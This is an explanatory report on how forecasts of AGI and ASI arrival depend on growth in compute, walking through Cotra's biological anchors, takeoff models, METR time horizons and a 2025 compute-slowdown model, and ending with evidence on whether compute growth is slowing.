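# How much AGI and ASI timelines depend on scaling compute, and whether the two terms can be told apart

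## What is being forecast, and what counts as compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that greatly exceeds human performance across virtually all of them. "Timelines" are estimates of when either will arrive. Many forecasters start from computing power, or "compute". They project how much of it developers will have each year and compare that with how much they think AGI would need. This report covers how much the resulting dates depend on compute growing, and whether AGI and ASI are distinct enough for a forecaster to give each its own date. The two questions are connected because forecasters who expect the same growth in compute will still give different dates if they have different kinds of AI in mind.

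### Two loosely drawn targets

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. One requires AI that can do most economically valuable work. Another requires AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a third requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

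They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. Part of the gap may reflect the time employers need to put a capability to use. But Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in two ways, once as machines that outperform people at every task and once as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

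They suggest distinguishing between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it enters wide use, and when it starts to change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could then both be right.

The working definition of AGI above leaves open which humans set the standard, on which tasks, and how reliably the AI has to meet it. The idea of ASI is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the word for an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Google DeepMind researchers have since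 proposed a higher standard, which compares the AI with large groups of experts.

Good also argued that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. This argument still shapes the forecasts. If machines begin doing something like this at or before human level, ASI could follow AGI quickly and without much extra hardware.

### Compute, and what stretches it

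Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. This was the largest training run Epoch knew of when it published the figure. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of these operations a second and would need about 16,000 years to perform that many.

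According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of this growth comes from higher spending rather than better chips. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, which together give compute growth of a little over fivefold a year.

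Training is only one use of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the big developers' computing capacity among research, training and inference (running finished models). So "compute" in a forecast may mean the largest single training run, one company's whole fleet, or every AI chip in the world, and these grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold and OpenAI's threefold.

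Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. The essay estimates from this that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, which compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

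Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date, so it measures hardware and efficiency gains in the same unit. With 2020 as the reference date, gpt-oss-20b has between 30 and 3,000 times the effective compute of GPT-3, although training both models took the same number of operations.

A range that wide is normal here. In the essay's literature survey, central estimates of algorithmic progress run from threefold to twentyfold a year, and the essayist's own guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimates are uncertain because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took, so researchers infer the trend from a handful of releases. This can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which at an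 annual rate is an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates that are much closer together, with compute requirements halving every eight, six and seven and a half months (about a three- to fourfold reduction a year). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the three is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

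Scaling laws are curves that researchers fit to past training runs to predict a model's error on unseen text from its size, data and compute. Each curve is roughly a power law, so doubling an input cuts the error by about the same fraction each time. If one doubling of compute cuts the error by 5%, for example, the next cuts the remaining error by 5% but takes twice as much additional compute. The curve doesn't indicate how low the error must be for a model to count as AGI.

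### Measuring what comes out

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Forecasters rely heavily on two measures of the model's capability, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The nonprofit METR publishes its measurements and explains its procedure on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the chance of success changes with task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

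For GPT-5 that length is about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works. Its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and agents do worse on messier work than on METR's clean, self-contained tasks. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an uncertainty that is often a factor of two in either direction. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which makes the measure weakest for the long tasks that matter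 most to a forecast of AGI.

According to Epoch AI, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Most benchmarks stop being informative within one to three years, once the best models score near the top. The index addresses this by comparing the results of models tested on both of two benchmarks to infer which is harder, and giving more credit for success on harder benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, GPT-5 mini has an ECI score of about 142. It scores 78% on a mock version of a high-school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

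The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and no score represents AGI. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

Both measures have climbed faster since developers began using reinforcement learning (RL) heavily. In RL, a model that has already learned from text attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for example when a program it writes passes its tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, owe much to this stage of training. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. If time horizon doubles with every five points, 14 points a year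 would mean that it grows sevenfold each year, and 6 points a little over twofold.

RL makes it hard to split progress into compute and algorithms, because it is a new method that also uses a growing amount of compute. A training stage that starts with little compute can, for a while, grow much faster than the total. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If that is right, some of the recent speed came from a one-off shift of compute into RL. The ECI had not visibly slowed by early November 2026, when Epoch AI still described its rise as linear.

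### How much of the growth is compute

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that first appeared in June 2026, put the pieces together. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. A decade of that would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

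Hardware and spending are the compute part, and together they give 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. To see how much of the total growth this part supplies, take logarithms:

direct compute share = ln(compute growth) / ln(effective compute growth)

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the total can be calculated from its logarithm. If compute and algorithms each improved tenfold, effective compute would rise a hundredfold and each would account for half. With the DeepMind figures, compute's share is ln 3.75 / ln 11.25, or about 55%. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, which would raise the growth in effective compute to 22.5-fold and lower compute's share to about 42%.

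The compute figure is open to argument too. The DeepMind report has money growing 2.5-fold and then multiplies by better chips. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold for chips sold already includes the better chips, so on that measure compute grows 2.5-fold in total. Frontier training runs, on the other hand, have grown fivefold. The choice makes a visible difference:

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms 3× | Algorithms 6× | Algorithms 10× |
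|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (all AI chips sold) | 45% | 34% | 28% |
| 3.75× (Genewein and colleagues) | 55% | 42% | 36% |
| 5× (frontier training runs) | 59% | 47% | 41% |

Compute supplies a large part of the growth in every cell, but never as much as two thirds.

These percentages count only compute's direct contribution, but algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. Some methods work well only at scale. An Epoch AI essay describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the full set of changes between the old design and a modern Transformer yields a gain of more than 20,000-fold. On this account, much of what researchers record as algorithmic progress came from running a few good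 ideas on ever more compute. Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work at scale, since many that look good in small trials fail in large ones.

The experiment stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, though, so the 20,000 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The essayist also thinks that better training data explains much of the gain, and points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. But if even part of the scale effect is real, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the dependence on compute is greater than the table suggests.

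### Three different claims about compute

People who argue about compute and AGI often conflate three claims: that compute has driven past progress, that more compute will be enough for AGI, and that the date of AGI depends on how fast compute grows.

The view that scaling was the main driver of the last decade's progress has wide support, including from Genewein and colleagues and Epoch AI. Most of the evidence is correlational, however. Money, talent and data grew along with compute, and no controlled comparison separates their effects.

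Past growth can't settle whether more compute will be enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish two doubts: scaling laws might stop holding, or they might hold and still not lead to general intelligence. Optimists reply that the laws have held over several orders of magnitude, that larger models can do a wider range of things, and that there is no principled reason to expect a failure at any particular size. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that today's language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, and on that view bigger ones would lack them too. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether today's methods suffice for AGI, let alone ASI.

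The claim about dates can hold even if compute is not enough, because researchers may need large machines to find the missing ideas. Compute can also have a fairly weak effect on dates even if it is enough, because better algorithms might provide most of the gains. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. At the DeepMind rate of 11.25-fold growth a year, that takes about 2.9 years. If compute stays fixed while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, it takes 6.3 years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it takes 2.2 years with compute growing and 3.9 with compute fixed. Fixing compute therefore delays AGI by about 3.4 years in the first case and 1.6 in the second, and both delays are longer if algorithmic progress slows down with the hardware.

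## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from brain-sized training runs

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used these estimates to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was about 2050. The forecast depends almost entirely on compute. It accounts for better algorithms only by reducing the compute required, and it doesn't account for AI speeding up its own research.

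Before Cotra, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had based AGI forecasts on the number of operations the brain performs each second. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

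The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that a Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a hundred times the usual central estimate for the brain. But nobody could train a brain-sized network to run on it, because training a network takes far more compute than running it. Cotra therefore based her forecast on the compute needed for training.

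### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the brain's speed at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. The brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one operation, which gives the middle of that range, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra multiplied this by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so her model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thought.

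To get from the compute needed to run the model to the compute needed to train it, Cotra used six "anchors", each a different estimate of how much compute it took to "train" a human being.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to grow from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, in 2019. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low. Existing models needed much more experience than people do (GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read), and babies may start with knowledge that evolution supplied. She raised the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. She then lowered the probability she gave to amounts of compute that companies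 could already afford, since some company would probably have built transformative AI if so little were enough, and this moved the median to 10²⁸.

Three of the anchors concern neural networks, and together they have most of the weight. For these the calculation is:

training compute = compute per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Larger networks need more data points, and Cotra took the number from scaling laws, assuming a network with about 3×10¹⁴ parameters (the values that training adjusts). The middle term is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience the model has to process before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. In Alexander's examples, the horizon is one second for playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for starting a company.

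Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution developed that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need equally slow feedback. But skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and human ratings might stand in for long-term results. She considered three cases, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

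For the genome anchor, she assumed a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the total operations of every animal brain since the first neurons, assuming 10²¹ creatures alive at any moment, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, over 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
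|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The weights are as Alexander reports them. Epoch AI's summary swaps the short- and long-horizon weights. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

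### When the run becomes affordable

Cotra then projected that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it would buy 4×10¹⁷ in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4×10²⁶. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, they would be four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, making the run equivalent to 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The anchor requires 3×10³⁴, about 20 million times more. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending hits its ceiling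 in the early 2040s, and more slowly afterwards, reaching the required amount in 2044.

Cotra did this with probability distributions and all six anchors. According to Epoch AI, she got about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Cotra (2022) recalled that these results roughly matched her all-things-considered view at the time.

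Compute's share of the growth, again calculated with logarithms, is about 86% from AlphaStar to 2025 and about 69% from 2025 until spending reaches its ceiling. Both shares are higher than any calculated from recent data.

The method also does little to distinguish AGI from ASI. It bases the compute requirement on the brain, so the wording of the target hardly affects the date. Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. Forecasting a separate date for ASI this way would be difficult because there is no natural example of ASI whose "training" compute could be estimated.

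### Adding AI that does AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's later model GATE kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and added a feedback loop. According to the AI Futures Project, both models split AI research and development into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and software becomes more efficient, which makes it possible to automate more tasks even if the hardware stays the same. The loop doesn't necessarily keep accelerating, because both models assume that further improvements become harder to find.

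In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson still assumed that AGI would come from improving and scaling existing methods. With his chosen settings, his model gave 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated versions of the model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters.

One of those updates, by John Crox in 2025, put the date at about 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms brought the forecast forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's estimate that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is much harder to check than a count of FLOP.

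### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using Crox's comparison with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but she did not account for developers running their training for longer. She also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. By Alexander's account, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

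Cotra forecast raw compute well. Her inputs imply a largest training run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4. But her trend implies that algorithms would become about four times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, whereas a threefold improvement each year would have made them 243 times as efficient.

The error came mostly from a single paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to two to three years because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on transformative AI. Later research found instead that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the savings, than at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on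 this input than on any other. Using the 16-month halving time unadjusted would have closed only about a third of the gap, because it amounts to an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

Rerunning the simplified medium-horizon calculation shows how much each input matters:

| Assumptions | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's trends | 2044 |
| Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, up to the same spending ceiling | 2044 |
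| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months from 2020 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 | 2032 |
| Faster compute and threefold algorithms | 2030 |

Faster growth in compute does not change the forecast date on its own, because spending reaches 1% of output before 2044 either way. Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 12 years. So the input for algorithms contributed most to the error in the forecast date, even though this forecast depends on compute more than any other does.

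Alexander argues that the strange choice of anchors mattered little, since keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This is partly because growth is exponential, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years at the 2.5-fold rate, and by about one year at the actual rate. But the network anchors are a thousandfold or more apart, and a thousandfold difference moves the date by nearly eight years at the slower rate.

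He also thinks METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's refers to how long feedback takes during training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still manage long tasks. A better test is to compare training compute in Cotra's own units, FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in those units. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed, so that median was probably too low. The short-horizon median remains untested because it is about a hundred times larger than Grok 4's total.

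Readers who tried varying the inputs could easily have missed the problem. In 2022 Alexander made algorithms improve faster, but he also made chips improve more slowly and lowered the spending ceiling. These changes partly cancelled out, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for the trends in algorithms and prices. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median, and using ranges would probably have raised that figure.

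### Why the brain should be the yardstick

A more basic objection remains even after the trends are corrected. Cotra assumes that a network trained with brain-like amounts of compute would have brain-like abilities, but nothing in the calculation shows this. Alexander's 2022 review parodies the reasoning with a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon already does, and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. Ship size is easy to measure and has been growing for centuries, but it isn't what gets a ship into space. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors for similar reasons and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant.

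Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, which is a more modest and more plausible claim. If repeating all of evolution would produce a mind, the compute that evolution used is a rough upper limit on the compute needed. That much compute would still help only a developer who knows how to set up the search.

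Alexander wrote that by early 2026 no such paradigm shift had occurred and the scaling laws had mostly held. Yudkowsky had nonetheless expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and his timing looks more accurate than hers.

The AI Futures Project defends this whole family of forecasts by pointing to what it calls a surprisingly good record. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg made their predictions decades ago, and these seem to hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. This is some evidence for taking compute seriously, but it's thin. Few of those contemporaries wrote down a date, so the comparison relies on a guess about what they thought. Moravec's first date has already proved wrong, and his second is 30 years after it. The other dates are still open because nobody has yet built an AI that everyone accepts as AGI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts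 among the field's main weaknesses. If AGI does arrive in the late 2020s, Kurzweil and Legg will have been more accurate than Cotra with a cruder method that ignored the compute needed for training, which would suggest that luck played a large part. The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain to set the requirement in its own model, and extrapolates from benchmark results instead.

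## A 2025 model of what slower compute growth would do

Extrapolating from benchmark results avoids having to guess how much compute a brain-like model needs, but a plot of time horizons against dates leaves out compute, so it can't be used to forecast what happens if companies add chips more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include compute in their forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from two trends. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially. From these trends and two equations, they derive that time horizon grows in proportion to compute.

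### From two equations to one rule

The first equation connects a model's time horizon, Y, to its effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F stands for any smooth relationship between effective compute and time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which A rises. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, and λ controls how much a larger E helps. β is positive, so each 1% gain in efficiency is harder to find than the one before. Economists have used this form since the 1990s to describe research in general.

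Growth rates here are logarithmic, as in the earlier share formula, so fourfold growth a year counts as twice as fast as twofold, and the growth of effective compute is the growth of C plus the growth of A. If γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%, then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute raises this rate, and better algorithms lower it, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. If algorithms improve too quickly for the available compute, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. The rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

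growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the rate gets halfway to this balance within months, so they ignore the adjustment period. They also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Substituting gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, so the ratio between those rates is constant, and γ must also stay constant as models get bigger. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves it in log terms, time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

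Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, would give a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. For λ/β they use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. Since 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) is about 0.89, time horizon should grow nearly as fast as compute, and the two did grow at nearly the same rate in OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025.

In this model, the whole trend depends on growth in compute. By the share formula used earlier, compute directly supplies 1/1.95 of the growth in effective compute, or about 51%, which is close to the 55% from Google DeepMind's figures. Algorithms supply the other 49%, but they keep up their pace only because experimental compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would improve more and more slowly, whereas the earlier example of AGI at 1,000 times today's effective compute had them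 still improving threefold a year.

We can't tell from the historical data which is right, because compute never stopped growing. The causal claim comes from the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues say they left researchers out of that equation mainly because doing so is plausible and keeps the result simple.

### A test on models of different sizes

They could test whether γ is constant. If it is, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon and compute are both plotted on log scales, and the lines for families with different algorithms should have the same slope.

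Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and estimated the remaining time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points. They let each family have its own starting level on each benchmark and fitted a single slope to all the points. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906), though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

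The flattening may come partly from Meta training every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data to use its compute efficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss with an ideal balance of model size and data. The R² rose to 0.949, but a slight bend remained.

This is better evidence than the trend over time, because the algorithms stay fixed while compute varies. But it tests only the first equation, not whether algorithmic progress needs experimental compute. Without that assumption, compute no longer explains everything. Both families also came out in 2024, before developers relied heavily on RL. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

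They also use γ to estimate algorithmic progress. They infer the growth in effective compute from the time-horizon trend, then subtract the growth in training compute, which leaves about 3.5-fold a year for algorithms. That agrees well with other estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

### The forecast, and what it leaves out

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–30 rate afterwards. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows roughly on trend until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

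In the model, slower compute growth delays AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay relative to the simple trend is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 after the first 28 months, a milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one five doublings away arrives 7 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 28 months late.

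The dates are also sensitive to the slight bend in the data. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven, so the direction of the forecast deserves more trust than its dates.

None of these dates is for AGI or ASI. Getting an AGI date from this model requires choosing how long a task the AI must complete and how reliably, and a stricter choice makes the date both later and more dependent on compute. The scale fits ASI badly because it measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, which is undefined for tasks no person can do.

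The model's most important omission is research labour. Because the second equation contains only experimental compute, the model rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results would apply only until such an explosion begins.

An appendix adds labour, L, to the model by replacing E^λ with (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ. It sets α to about 0.67, which gives labour twice the weight of experimental compute, and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the seven-month doubling time becomes about 13 months instead of 14.

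Adding labour changes so little partly because companies hire people slowly. With the same numbers, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep time horizon on its old trend. No company can hire that fast, but one whose AI could do a researcher's job might add labour at that rate by running more copies, if it had enough compute.

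AI can't yet do all of that job. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Is compute growth slowing?

World sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. Any further slowing may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its new Rubin chips, but according to Epoch AI it had not recorded any sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

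The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Developers can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

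In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, but renting it adds nothing to the world's supply of computing power.

OpenAI's plans already imply a mild slowdown. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The company also forecast that its data centres would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

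Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, their growth depends on how much the whole industry can spend. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, spending must rise about 2.7-fold a year for new compute to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

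Capital spending by the companies paying for most of the build-out is already close to what they earn. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by the third quarter of 2026 Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on track to spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, and even that would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

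Factory capacity also limits how many chips companies can buy, however much they spend. Epoch AI identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. An AI chip needs very fast memory right beside its processor, and packaging joins the two. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* identifies slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment as further constraints. It projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies.

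That projection is hard to reconcile with compute growing 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, which implies about a third more computing power per watt each year. At that rate, 2.5-fold growth in compute needs about 1.9 times as much power each year, or 23 times as much after five years. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, but even 10 gigawatts running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours. Multiplying that by 23 gives about 2,000 terawatt-hours, twice what the agency projects for all data centres. So either the agency's projection is far too low, or chip efficiency will improve much faster than it has been, or compute growth will slow well before 2030.

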